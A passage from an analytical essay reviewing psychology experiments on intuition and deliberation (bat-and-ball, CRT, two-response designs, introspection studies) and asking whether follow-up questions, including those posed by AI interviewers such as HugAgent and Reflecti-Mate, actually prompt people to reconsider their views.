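The figures relevant to follow-up questions are in the last column, and neither differs reliably from zero. Under the deadline, people gave on average over half a correct answer fewer out of five, and they recovered most or all of that loss when they had time to think. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a gain of much more than a quarter of a correct answer would be hard to reconcile with the results.

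Some of the improvement between first and second answers came from correcting slips rather than overriding intuition. On the three problems from the original Cognitive Reflection Test, about 20 per cent of the control group gave at least one wrong answer that wasn't the intuitive one. Among first answers under the deadline, this rose to 38 per cent in one version and 44 per cent in the other. Someone who picks "9 pence" in a hurry has probably misread the question or clicked at random, and can correct that on a second look without reconsidering the intuitive answer, 10 pence.

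Most people also missed the deadline. Only 24 per cent of first answers in the standard version, and 28 per cent in the other, came within five seconds, and the typical first answer took eight or nine seconds. Many of these supposedly intuitive answers may therefore have involved some deliberation. Bago and De Neys avoid this problem by discarding late answers. If Isler and Yilmaz had enforced their limit, first answers would probably have been worse and the apparent gain larger, although the second question would have been no more effective.

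Lawson, Larrick and Soll reached a similar result, also in 2020, with problems about probability and statistics. They had 1,706 people each answer 12 problems and used written instructions instead of deadlines. They told one group to give the very first answer that came to mind, another to reflect deeply on each problem, and a control group only to give their best answer. Another group gave a quick answer and then a considered one.

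| Instruction | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer (control) | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 61.6% |
| Answer quickly, then reflect: first answer | 50.7% |
| Answer quickly, then reflect: second answer | 59.1% |

People who gave two answers improved by 8.4 percentage points, but ended only 0.2 points above the control group. The reflective group scored 9.4 points higher than the quick group; 6.7 of those points arose because hurrying lowered scores, and 2.7 because reflecting raised them. The benefit of reflecting is doubtful because it was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' main analyses, and not after they adjusted for how much people already knew about the relevant rules of probability. People told to reflect did spend longer on the problems than the control group, which suggests they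 tried to follow the instructions.

Many experiments have compared a quick or emotional condition with a slow or reasoned one without a control group. Isler and Yilmaz's results suggest how misleading this can be. People told to rely on emotion averaged 1.44, and people told to rely on reason averaged 2.25, a difference of d = 0.55. The control group averaged 2.24, so almost all of the difference came from the appeal to emotion. Without that group, a researcher might have credited the appeal to reason.

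This applies to interviews, because interviewers don't normally rush people through the first question. Someone who answers at their own pace starts at the control group's level and has no rushed first answer to make up for. Neither experiment asked people who had answered freely to think again, so neither measured exactly what "are you sure?" adds after an unhurried answer. But they do show that the large gains in two-response experiments are poor evidence that it adds much.

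The timing of explanations may also matter. People who knew from the start that they would have to explain each answer, and who submitted the answer and explanation together, averaged 2.55, compared with 2.22 for those who explained themselves only after committing to a quick answer. The difference is only suggestive, because its statistical significance is borderline and the groups also differed in other ways. But it fits the idea that people who have already answered tend to look for reasons to keep their answer. For an interviewer, telling people at the beginning that they will have to explain their views might therefore work better than asking "why?" after hearing an opinion.

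### Telling people to think again

Meyer and Frederick came closer to testing "are you sure?" in their 59 experiments on the bat-and-ball problem. Some used a version in which the bat and ball cost $110 together, the tempting wrong answer is $10 and the right answer is $5. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, a blog post about the research, lists the hints they tried. They warned some people that the problem was "trickier than it looks". They told others that the answer was not $10 and let them try again. Every hint increased the number of right answers, but a majority answered correctly only when the researchers gave them the solution.

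One hint asked people to consider, before responding, whether the answer could be $5. Anyone who tries $5 can see within a few seconds that it fits. Yet most people still answered $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), a post on an economics blog. In the most extreme version, the researchers told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter 5 in the blank. Marginal Revolution reports that 23 per cent still got it wrong, while the other post reports that 18 per cent answered $10. Both figures could be right if the other 5 per cent gave a different wrong answer.

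People who don't copy an answer printed in front of them probably aren't reading properly or are amusing themselves. Marginal Revolution suggests the second explanation, and says that repeating the experiment with money at stake would have been worthwhile but probably wouldn't change much. Isler and Yilmaz's finding that paying 20 pence per right answer improved results only slightly supports that doubt. Inattention is also unlikely to explain everyone who kept the wrong answer. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of online participants stuck to 10 cents after learning that it was wrong, far more than the fifth or so who failed to copy the answer.

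Meyer and Frederick use the hints to sort people into groups. The "reflective" solve the problem unaided. The "careless" answer $10 but find the right answer once they know theirs is wrong. The "hopeless" are unable or unwilling to find it even then. A follow-up question can help only the careless, and there were fewer of them than the researchers had expected. Meyer and Frederick conclude that the people most in need of further deliberation "benefit little from whatever additional deliberation can be induced".

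One reason is that people who answer $10 are often certain of it. Most said they were 100 per cent sure, which fits Thompson's finding that a strong feeling of rightness discourages rethinking. An experiment that Meyer describes in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* suggests another reason. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group worked out both prices from the usual problem, and most arrived at the same wrong figures. Everyone was then asked whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought so, because the difference is obviously $90, but three-quarters of the second group said it was $100.

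This result is worrying for anyone who relies on follow-up questions. The question about the difference was short, specific and directed at the mistake, and people who had not already given an answer for the prices got it right. Those who had given one could presumably subtract just as well, but they used the question to defend their answer. People are unlikely to be more detached about their politics than about the price of an imaginary ball.

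Repeatedly telling people that they are wrong doesn't help much. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, gave people 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and 15 similar problems without a tempting wrong answer, split into three blocks. During the middle block, half the participants were told after each problem whether they were right. On average, this feedback didn't improve their performance significantly more than repetition alone.

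A few people improved after feedback. Even before it, they had slowed down more than others when a problem contained a lure, and they spent longer thinking after learning that an answer was wrong. This agrees with De Neys's view that deliberation begins when people sense a conflict between intuitions. People could use the feedback only if they already half suspected that something was wrong.

The samples were small, however. *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019), a conference poster about the same research, lists 80 participants for the study that compared people with and without feedback. With 40 people in each group, an experiment would miss an effect of d = 0.4 more than half the time. The results therefore rule out a very large effect of feedback but not a moderate one. In another study on the poster, 62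 people worked through 50 versions of the problem without feedback, and most were still giving the lure at the end.

### Explaining the principle

People do much better if someone explains the mistake to them. Boissin and colleagues explained the bat-and-ball problem in a few sentences. They avoided algebra, so as not to make people anxious, and didn't tell anyone that their own answer was wrong. Before and after the explanation, people solved other versions of the problem in the two-response format, with a memory task and an eight-second limit for the first answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers to problems with a lure.

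| Study and group | First answers: before | First answers: after | Final answers: before | Final answers: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, explanation | 11.2% | 41.2% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Study 1, control | 11.5% | 23.4% | 17.2% | 26.6% |
| Study 2, explanation | 8.3% | 54.0% | 15.3% | 62.5% |
| Study 2, control | 5.2% | 11.3% | 6.4% | 12.1% |

In the second study, which used three explanations instead of two, final answers improved by 47 percentage points in the group that read them and by 6 in the control group. That is far more than anyone has achieved with delays or hints. More surprisingly, first answers improved almost as much. After reading the explanations, people gave correct first and final answers on 52 per cent of problems and corrected a wrong first answer on only 10 per cent. According to Boissin and colleagues, the benefit to first answers lasted at least two months.

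People might have learned a trick, such as halving whatever number comes to mind, without understanding why it works. To check, the researchers asked participants in the second study to justify their answer to the last problem. Of the 32 people in the explanation group who got it right, 22 gave a correct justification, so most of them seem to have understood. Meyer has a different reservation about this kind of research. He thinks it important to distinguish having an intuition from quickly applying a method one has already learned, and a person who has just read three explanations could well be applying a learned method. The eight-second limit is tight, since people normally need more than 30 seconds to solve the problem, but it may be enough for someone who knows exactly what to do.

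Either way, the explanation raised scores without making people deliberate more over each problem. They thought about the principle once, while reading, and then found the right answers quickly. Puzzle scores are therefore an imperfect sign of deliberation, because a technique can also raise them by giving people knowledge. The trainings that Isler and Yilmaz tested may also have worked partly this way.

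Lawson, Larrick and Soll also found that knowledge mattered more than effort. At least a day before the main problems, they gave people simpler questions that depended on the same rules but had no lure. One asked people to rank how likely it was that a woman's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that both were true. Ranking the last option least likely shows some grasp of the rule that the Linda problem tests. In the control group, people who got both of the simple questions about a rule wrong solved 26.5 per cent of the harder problems that depended on it, compared with 68.5 per cent for people who got both right. That 42-point gap is much larger than the 2.7 points gained by telling people to reflect. Part of the gap probably reflects other differences in reasoning ability, since the researchers didn't assign people to know the rules.

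The researchers tested whether an instruction to reflect helps people who know the relevant rule, and so have something to recall, and found no sign that it does. Evidently, people who know a rule don't always think of it when a problem calls for it, even if they take their time.

A better question can sometimes bring the right idea to mind without any explanation. The blog post on Meyer and Frederick's research describes a problem in which 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, and people have to complete the sentence "1 in ___ people smoke". Most average 10 and 30 and answer 20. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the right answer is 15, because 3 of every 30 men and 1 of every 30 women smoke, which is 4 people in 60. Only 7 per cent solved it. When the researchers wrote "3 in 30 men" instead of "1 in 10", 49 per cent did. People could still take a simple average, but averaging 3 and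 1 gives 2 in 30, or 1 in 15.

The new wording made the problem easier without instructing anyone to think harder, and it improved results far more than most such instructions did. For an interviewer, this suggests putting effort into the content of a follow-up question. If a man supports street cameras, "Are you sure?" gives him nothing new to consider, while "would you still want them if the footage were kept for ten years?" gives him a particular case to think through. But the second question may also raise something he hadn't considered, and if he then changes his mind, the interviewer has contributed to his new opinion.

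## How follow-up questions are used in interviews

Interviewers tend to ask people to say more, give a reason, or imagine that something were different, and seldom ask "are you sure?" These requests call for different kinds of mental work. On Evans and Stanovich's definition, a question most clearly calls for deliberation when people have to suppose something they don't believe in order to answer it properly.

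### Five kinds of question

The examples in the table all concern a proposal to install street cameras.

| Kind | Example | Does it need a supposition? | How someone could reply without deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | "Tell me more about that." | No | Repeat the first answer in other words |
| Justify | "Why do you support the cameras?" | No | Recite a familiar reason |
| Explain a mechanism | "How would they reduce burglary?" | Often, to imagine the cameras at work | Recall an explanation heard elsewhere |
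| Suppose | "What if the footage were deleted after two days?" | Yes | Reject the premise, or consult the same general feeling |
| Consider the opposite | "Suppose the cameras turned out to be a mistake. What went wrong?" | Yes | Quote an opponent's slogan |

A follow-up question that asks for a mechanism is the hardest kind to classify as prompting intuition or deliberation. Someone who has never thought about how cameras reduce burglary has to work through a chain of events, remembering each step while finding the next. The burglar notices the camera, fears being identified, and then either gives up or goes to the next street, in which case the town as a whole may be no better off. But someone who read about this last year can repeat what they read.

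No wording guarantees deliberation, but some follow-up questions make repetition easier to spot. Suppose a man has said that cameras keep people safe. If he repeats this when asked to say more, he has arguably done what the interviewer asked. If he repeats it when asked about deleted footage, he plainly hasn't answered the question, and the interviewer can try again. Repetition is harder to spot when the reply is only a number. If he rates his support at 7 out of 10 after hearing about the two-day limit, the rating may reflect thought about the limit or only a general liking for cameras.

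People who design interviews tend to sort follow-ups by what the interviewer will learn. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, describe an automated interviewer that has three broad strategies: probing a subject for more depth, pursuing something relevant that the person has raised unexpectedly, and moving on. They define the value of an interview as

U = αC − βL + γE

C is how well the interview covers the planned topics, E is how well it covers relevant topics the interviewee raised, and L is the burden on the interviewee. The researcher chooses the weights α, β and γ.

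Suppose α and γ are 1, β is 0.1 and each question adds 1 to L. A question that should raise the coverage of one subject from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth asking, because it adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the total. Asking an interviewee whether she is sure about a subject she has already covered fully would lower the total by 0.1, unless her reply raised something new. Making her reconsider would not in itself add to the total. This suits SparkMe's purpose of gathering information, but an interviewer can score very well on this formula without making anyone reconsider their answers.

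Anugraha and colleagues apply dual-process theory to the interviewer, which is a program, rather than to the person being interviewed. One part of the program chooses each question as the conversation goes along, while another periodically simulates several possible continuations and recommends the most promising one.

### The HugAgent chatbot

Li and colleagues apply dual-process theory to the person being interviewed. Their chatbot builds a map of the person's causal beliefs and uses it to choose questions. The map starts with only the person's stance, such as their support for surveillance cameras. After each answer, a language model looks for new concepts and adds them to a queue. A concept moves from the queue to the map once the person has mentioned it often enough or with enough confidence.

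Arrows on the map show which things the person believes influence others, in which direction and how strongly. If a woman says that cameras deter burglars and that this is why she wants them, the map gains an arrow from cameras to burglary and another from burglary to her support. Concepts that come up in several answers or are central to the person's explanation become "anchors".

The interview has two stages. Until the map has at least three anchors, the chatbot only looks for more concepts, with questions like "Tell me more about public safety." After that it chooses among four kinds of question in order of priority, and it never goes back to the first stage.

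| Priority | Purpose | When the chatbot uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect an anchor to the person's stance | An anchor has no arrow leading from it | "How does privacy protection affect your support for surveillance?" |
| 2 | Find new concepts or causes | Throughout the first stage, and later for the anchor with the fewest known causes | "What factors influence government oversight?" |
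| 3 | Establish the direction and strength of a link | An arrow lacks these details | "How does technological advancement affect privacy protection?" |
| 4 | Fill remaining gaps | Three or fewer questions remain and there is little else to ask | "Anything else important we have not discussed?" |

The chatbot stops as soon as no new anchors are appearing, the patterns of reasoning on the map have settled, or further answers would add too little information about the person's likely stances. These are reasonable signs that the map is finished, but they could appear whether the person has thought the subject through or just keeps repeating the same point.

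Most of these questions ask for elaboration or for causes. The questions about causes could lead someone to work out a mechanism, but the chatbot usually also asks whether the effect is positive or negative and how strong it is, which people can answer with "positive, very strong". It sometimes asks a vague hypothetical question as well, such as whether "small changes" in something like safety would alter the person's support.

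### The questionnaire and the retest

Participants first completed a questionnaire, which contained the more specific suppositions. Its zoning questions were about "upzoning", or allowing larger apartment buildings in areas of mostly single-family homes. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5, then gave new ratings for several hypothetical situations.

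For cameras, the situations were a fall in crime with some false arrests, a 48-hour limit on keeping footage, and control by the local community. For healthcare, they included the person's household saving $3,000 a year and a public system that covered only essential services. In one of the upzoning situations, rents fell by 10 to 15 per cent. Li and colleagues treat the new ratings as belief updates, but the ratings measure how people expect their views to change, which may differ from how their views would actually change.

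More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept 54 of them. They invited some participants back after 14 days to check how consistent their answers were. Eighteen completed the retest, and the researchers kept the 13 whose demographic details were consistent with their earlier answers. Their two sets of updated ratings matched about 86 per cent of the time.

The researchers counted two ratings as matching if they were within two points of each other on the ten-point scale, or within one point on the five-point scale. A person who first answered 6 out of 10 could therefore give anything from 4 to 8 the second time, which is half the scale, and a program that guessed at random scored 43 per cent by the same standard. The answers from these 13 people were still much more stable than chance. This stability is only weak evidence of deliberation, because a strong intuition can last two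 weeks as easily as a considered view.

### Whether the chatbot made people deliberate

Li and colleagues compared language models with one another and varied how much of each interview a model could see, but they had no comparison group of people who received no follow-up questions. They also report no independent evidence of deliberation, such as the effect of a memory task. When they write that the questions probe "System 2 style" reasoning, they are describing what they designed the questions to do.

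The study's main purpose was to test language models, which did not require proving that follow-up questions bring out deliberation. Anyone who cites it as evidence for that claim is citing an assumption. Other parts of the procedure could also have encouraged deliberation. Participants could type or speak, change an answer at any time, and review the whole interview before submitting it, so the follow-ups may have contributed little even to a thoughtful transcript.

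The paper includes one full interview, about upzoning, and describes the participant as "simulated or anonymized". The interview has 27 questions, more than the 8 to 20 the researchers give for the study. The participant's main worry is that cheaper apartments would bring in poorer residents and, with them, crime. Thirteen of the 27 answers mention crime or safety. The participant notices the repetition and answers the thirteenth question with "That's what I've been talking about this entire conversation".

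A few answers do add something. When asked about transport, the participant recalls being late for work because the buses were full. Later, the chatbot asks whether small changes in safety would affect support for upzoning. The participant supposes that a low-income building is unavoidable and suggests background checks on the tenants as the next best thing. This is the clearest sign of deliberation in the interview, since the participant accepts an unwelcome premise and works out what to do about it. But when the chatbot asks the same kind of question about affordability, the participant replies that lower rents are "not guaranteed" and returns to safety.

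Some of the questions were poor. One asked whether small changes in "Negative Effect" would alter support for upzoning. Apparently, the participant had repeated this phrase from the chatbot's standard wording, and the chatbot had then put it on the map as one of the participant's concepts. The participant reasonably answered that a negative effect is called that because it is bad for people. A long answer to a question like this may show only that the person is trying to be helpful.

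The rules for excluding participants make it harder still to judge how well the follow-ups worked. Li and colleagues removed people who kept making nearly identical statements, who mostly challenged the task instead of discussing the topic, who wrote too little, or whose maps had fewer than five concepts. These rules make sense for a benchmark that needs detailed interviews, but they also remove many of the people for whom follow-up questions had failed. The paper doesn't report how many people each rule excluded, so we can't tell from the 54 who remained how often such questions succeed.

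### Why later answers added little

Li and colleagues also tested how much of an interview a language model needs to predict the updated ratings. With five exchanges, models were right 66.2 per cent of the time, by the same generous standard as in the retest. Giving them more, up to the whole interview, never changed this by more than one percentage point. One model, analysed separately for each person and topic, had the same accuracy at every length in 43 per cent of cases.

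Another test used the interviews of 23 people about cameras. Replacing everything after the first seven exchanges with unrelated questions and answers about the weather left the predictions as good as before, or slightly better. Removing only the first seven exchanges sharply reduced their accuracy.

Late answers could fail to improve the models' predictions either because they were repetitive or because people had reconsidered their views. The models were predicting ratings from a questionnaire that people had filled in before the interview. If someone reconsidered their view of cameras in the fifteenth exchange, their answer would be a worse guide to those ratings. Repeating the questionnaire after the interview would help to distinguish these explanations.

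The models may also be part of the problem. On two of the three topics, longer interviews made a model more confident in its wrong predictions, which suggests it handled the extra material badly.

Li and colleagues warn that although open-ended interviews can produce shallow reactions, "excessive scaffolding may overwrite individual reasoning". In the upzoning interview, every question from the eleventh onwards asks about the direction of some influence on the person's support or on the policy, and most ask about its strength. Someone who answers 17 of these in a row may start to describe their opinion as a set of causes and effects, even if they had never thought of it that way. The researchers suggest lighter prompts, such as counterfactual questions. This is good advice, because counterfactual questions ask people to suppose something without imposing a structure on their answer.

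### Interviews with and without follow-ups

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared interviews with and without follow-up questions, a comparison that HugAgent lacks. They interviewed American homeowners about replacing windows and doors, and about a company that sells them. They randomly assigned people to one of two groups. In one, 139 people spoke to an AI interviewer that asked follow-ups until it had met a stated objective. In the other, 154 people recorded one spoken answer to each fixed question. The researchers separately recruited another 24 people for interviews with professional human interviewers.

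| Measure | AI interviewer with follow-ups | Fixed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Time the person spent speaking | 8.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Words spoken | 952 | 609 |
| Themes covered when describing the purchase, out of 9 | 7.29 | 5.90 |
| Average depth of those themes, from 1 to 4 | 2.56 | 2.31 |
| Share of the recording that was pauses | 27% | 20% |

The follow-ups drew out more information. People covered more themes in three of the four parts of the interview, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of their answers. In 24 interviews, the AI interviewer uncovered about 112 distinct customer needs on average, compared with 76 for the fixed questions and 109 for the human interviewers. Companies are interested largely because an interview with a human cost about five times as much as one with the AI.

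It is less clear that the follow-ups made people deliberate. In an example from the study, a man mentions noticing cracks in his window, and the AI asks, "Once you saw the cracks, what did you do next?" It then asks how he found contractors and chose one. These questions help him remember events in order, and each needs only a short answer. The fixed version asked people to cover in one reply what prompted the replacement, what research they did, who was involved, what they considered and how they narrowed it down. Organising that reply may have taken more working memory than answering the short questions one by one.

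People also paused more with the AI interviewer. Deng and colleagues mention extra thinking, hesitation and getting used to talking to an AI as possible reasons. Pauses are weak evidence of deliberation, since close choices and searching for a word can also cause them.

The researchers then gave each person's interview to a language model, which they call a "digital twin", and had it predict how that person would rate advertisements and rank marketing claims. Twins given the interview and some questionnaire answers generally did better than twins given only demographic details. But the follow-up questions made no detectable difference. Accuracy on the ratings was 0.743 with them and 0.742 without, on a scale from 0 to 1.

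Deng and colleagues suggest that probing produces reflective accounts of past decisions, while people react to advertisements quickly and intuitively. If so, the follow-ups may have prompted more deliberate thinking that didn't help predict those reactions. Or the reactions may have depended on matters that never came up in an interview about windows, however well the interviewer probed. Either would explain why a richer interview didn't lead to better predictions, so we can't tell from the result how much people deliberated.

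### Longer answers and better answers

Several recent studies judge AI interviewers by how much people say, but that depends on more than how hard they think. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and received about 65 per cent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, though with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point.

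*AInterviewer* (2026), which reports a pilot with a similar design and 40 participants, attributes the longer transcripts to the interviewer's speed. The human interviewers took longer to write their questions, so they could ask fewer.

In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), researchers asked participants whether an AI interview had been clear, comfortable and convenient. They point out that these ratings can't support claims about the depth or accuracy of the participants' answers.

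Adapting the questions to each person may not make them better. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes a study of product feedback in which GPT-4 was worse at drawing out detailed answers than a list of follow-ups written in advance. Two other studies in the review suggest that follow-ups written by a language model can lead to deeper answers. A researcher who carefully writes the list can make sure it includes questions that require people to suppose something, instead of leaving this to the model.

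### Scoring replies from System 1 to System 2

The content of an answer may show deliberation even if its length doesn't. Deng and colleagues used a language model to score people's explanations from 0 (intuitive, System 1) to 4 (analytical, System 2). These explanations were what people wrote or said about the marketing material, not their interview answers. They also used the model to score the digital twins' explanations, without labeling which explanations came from people and which came from twins.

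| Material | People's average score | Digital twins' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements sent by post | 1.31 | 2.18 |
| Television commercials | 1.60 | 2.23 |
| Rankings of marketing claims | 2.50 | 2.74 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that people reacted more intuitively than their twins, especially to images and videos. They may be right, but the score is weak evidence for it, because the questions differed along with the material. After an advertisement or commercial, the researchers asked what stood out and what could be improved. After a ranking, they asked people why they had preferred their first choice to the others, which calls for a comparison rather than an impression. The higher score for rankings could therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as the thinking behind the answer.

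The twins' scores raise a more basic doubt about whether the score measures deliberation. Deliberation in Evans and Stanovich's sense uses human working memory, which a language model doesn't have. Yet the twins scored higher than people on all three kinds of material, even though the researchers had instructed them to "use heuristics, not perfectly reasoned logic". The score directly measures whether an explanation reads like analysis, and a text can evidently score high without any human deliberation behind it.

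People can also get a high score without deliberating, by reciting practised arguments, or a low score after thinking hard. For example, someone who spends ten minutes imagining life under street cameras may say only that he would hate it, and score close to 0. The score may still be useful for comparing how people and language models express themselves, which was part of its purpose here.

### Reflecti-Mate

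A different chatbot shows how strongly the choice of questions can affect such measures. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) wanted to help people think about major decisions, such as whether to change jobs or have a child, without pushing them towards purely analytical reasoning. They aimed for "System 2-level elaboration" of every kind of thought, including emotions and hunches. On this view, people can deliberate about an intuition. Someone uneasy about a job offer, for example, can ask where the unease comes from.

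Participants first wrote down their thoughts on their own. The chatbot then sorted these into internal thoughts (such as feelings and values), external thoughts (such as money or other people's needs) and thoughts based on experience. It gave each thought a depth of 1 plus the number of details supporting it. If a woman thinking of moving to another city wrote one feeling with two supporting details and another with none, their depths would be 3 and 1, and her internal thoughts would total 4. If she wrote nothing about past experience, that category would score 0.

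At each turn, the chatbot either explored a neglected category or asked for more about a thought with little detail. It explored categories with prepared questions, such as what the person's "gut feelings" about the decision were or what lessons from the past might help. It asked for more detail by having a language model write a follow-up about something the person had said. Measuring depth by the number of supporting details rewards elaboration, the kind of reply people can most easily give without supposing anything.

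In the experiment, 64 people used this chatbot and 64 used a simpler one. Both used the same language model and were meant to help people think broadly and deeply, but the simpler one kept no record of which kinds of thought a person had neglected. Tarvirdians and colleagues then counted words associated with three kinds of thinking. "Cognitive" words included those about causes and insights, "emotional" words expressed positive or negative feelings, and "intuitive" words included past-tense verbs and words for seeing, hearing and feeling.

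People who used the simpler chatbot wrote in more cognitive language than people who used the adaptive one, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers sorted people into three groups by how they wrote at first: mostly reserved, emotional or intuitive. Cognitive language increased in all three groups with the simpler chatbot but hardly changed in any of them with the adaptive one. Ordinary follow-ups from a language model may therefore lead people who write differently to explain themselves in the same analytical style, which is close to what Li and colleagues feared from heavy scaffolding.

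Tarvirdians and colleagues also report that the simpler chatbot reduced the language that was initially most prominent in the emotional and intuitive groups. This finding is less convincing because the adaptive chatbot did the same. Emotional language in the emotional group fell equally with both (d = −1.14), and intuitive language in the intuitive group fell slightly more with the adaptive chatbot (−1.86 against −1.60). People chosen for an extreme score usually score closer to average the next time, even without an intervention. No group kept writing alone, so the study can't separate the effect of either chatbot from that of spending longer on the decision.

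The word counts also depend on what the chatbot asks about. Questions about gut feelings will prompt words for feelings, and questions about past experience will prompt past-tense verbs. If a man writes that he compared three mortgages last week and rejected the most expensive, "compared" and "rejected" count towards intuitive language, even though he is describing a deliberate choice. The researchers recognise the general problem and warn against treating the words as "direct evidence of engagement of a specific 'system'".

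Experimenters could test whether either measure tracks deliberation by asking everyone the same questions and seeing whether a memory task lowers the scores. If the task hardly changes the scores, the measure probably reflects how people usually talk.

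## Whether the reasons people give are the reasons they had

Wason and Evans proposed the first dual-process theory of reasoning in 1975 to explain why people gave good reasons for answers they hadn't reached by reasoning. In their account, intuition chose the answer and deliberation then produced a justification for it. This is a problem for the fourth step of the inference, that a reply to "why?" describes the thinking behind an opinion.

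Their evidence came from Wason's selection task. Suppose four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other", and people choose which cards to turn over to test it. The right choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 3. If the rule ends "there is *not* a 3 on the other", most people still choose A and 3. This time they are right, because an A paired with a 3 would break the rule. They seem to pick the cards the rule mentions and ignore the word "not".

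However, the reasons they gave changed with the rule. When the rule contained "not", people said they were looking for a card that would prove it false, which seems to show a good grasp of logic. Without "not", the same people said they wanted to prove the rule true. If they had used logic to make the first choice, they should have used it for the second too.

In a follow-up, the experimenters gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they received, and were generally very confident in them. This shows that people can justify an answer they didn't reach themselves, though not that they always do. Evans told Social Science Space that he has since proposed a way to reconcile this early theory with later theories, in which deliberation can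 correct intuition.

### Reasons as guesses

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

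In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered prompts, such as naming a detergent. That pair was expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such prompts, students gave the expected answer 20 per cent of the time if they had learned the related pair, and 10 per cent if they had not. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

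Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for a reason often look for something that would plausibly cause a person to act or feel as they did, rather than consulting any memory of how they decided. The best evidence for this comes from a study in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports were no better than guesses by people who hadn't had the experience.

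People who guess at their own reasons can still be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A woman who supports street cameras because burglars broke into her house last month will probably say so, but her neighbour could have given the same explanation without knowing her thoughts.

People can also be unaware that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt they had written freely moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People who have changed their minds may therefore sincerely tell an interviewer that they haven't.

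Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. But they were as bad at predicting what would influence people as the participants were at reporting it, so they could hardly have rigged the results. Critics have objected that they never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study that Nisbett ran with a colleague also found evidence that people had some access to their own processes. The experiments show that stated reasons can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

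### What people can report

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that the questions people were asked caused much of the inaccuracy in their explanations of their reasoning. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. They distinguished three levels of report by how much mental work a person has to do before speaking.

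| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words or numbers already in mind | Murmuring "340" while multiplying 17 by 24 |
| 2 | Puts something non-verbal into words | Describing a mental picture of a street with cameras |
| 3 | Selects, interprets or infers something | Explaining why they support the cameras |

Reports at the first two levels should leave the thinking unchanged, but third-level reports can alter it because people have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Most questions that begin with "why" require a third-level report.

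Ericsson and Simon had three objections to the studies that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. Some questions contained so much background information that people could work out an answer without consulting their memory. Many came too long after the event. Others required information that people couldn't have in memory, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group, whom they had never met. Nisbett and Wilson would say that people had no access to the process behind their choice of stockings, whereas Ericsson and Simon would say that people had never attended to the position of the stockings, so there was nothing to remember.

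The two sides agree more than their reputations suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people in these studies often inferred their reasons instead of remembering them. They also admit that they could only speculate about what people had been attending to in many of the studies. Both sides would distrust someone's explanation of an opinion they formed years ago.

Ericsson and Simon are more optimistic about reports that people make during a task. In card-sorting experiments reanalysed by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule and then sorted a card on each of 34,408 trials. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11. This consistency is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused the choice, since people may try to act in line with what they have just said.

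People's reports of their thinking become less complete with practice, because once a process is automatic, its intermediate steps no longer reach short-term memory. In an interview about a familiar subject, someone whose opinion has become automatic may accurately recall how they first reached it, but that isn't how they produced today's answer.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies to compare voicing thoughts with explaining them. Double and Birney (2019) report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that people who only said what they were thinking performed about as well as people who worked silently. People who had to give additional information, such as an explanation of their thinking, performed better.

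Double and Birney mention one exception. Older adults who thought aloud during Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern test, gained an average of 11 IQ points even though nobody asked them to explain anything. The same people showed no such gain on three other tasks, and researchers don't know why. Studies that ask people to think aloud therefore still need a control group that works silently.

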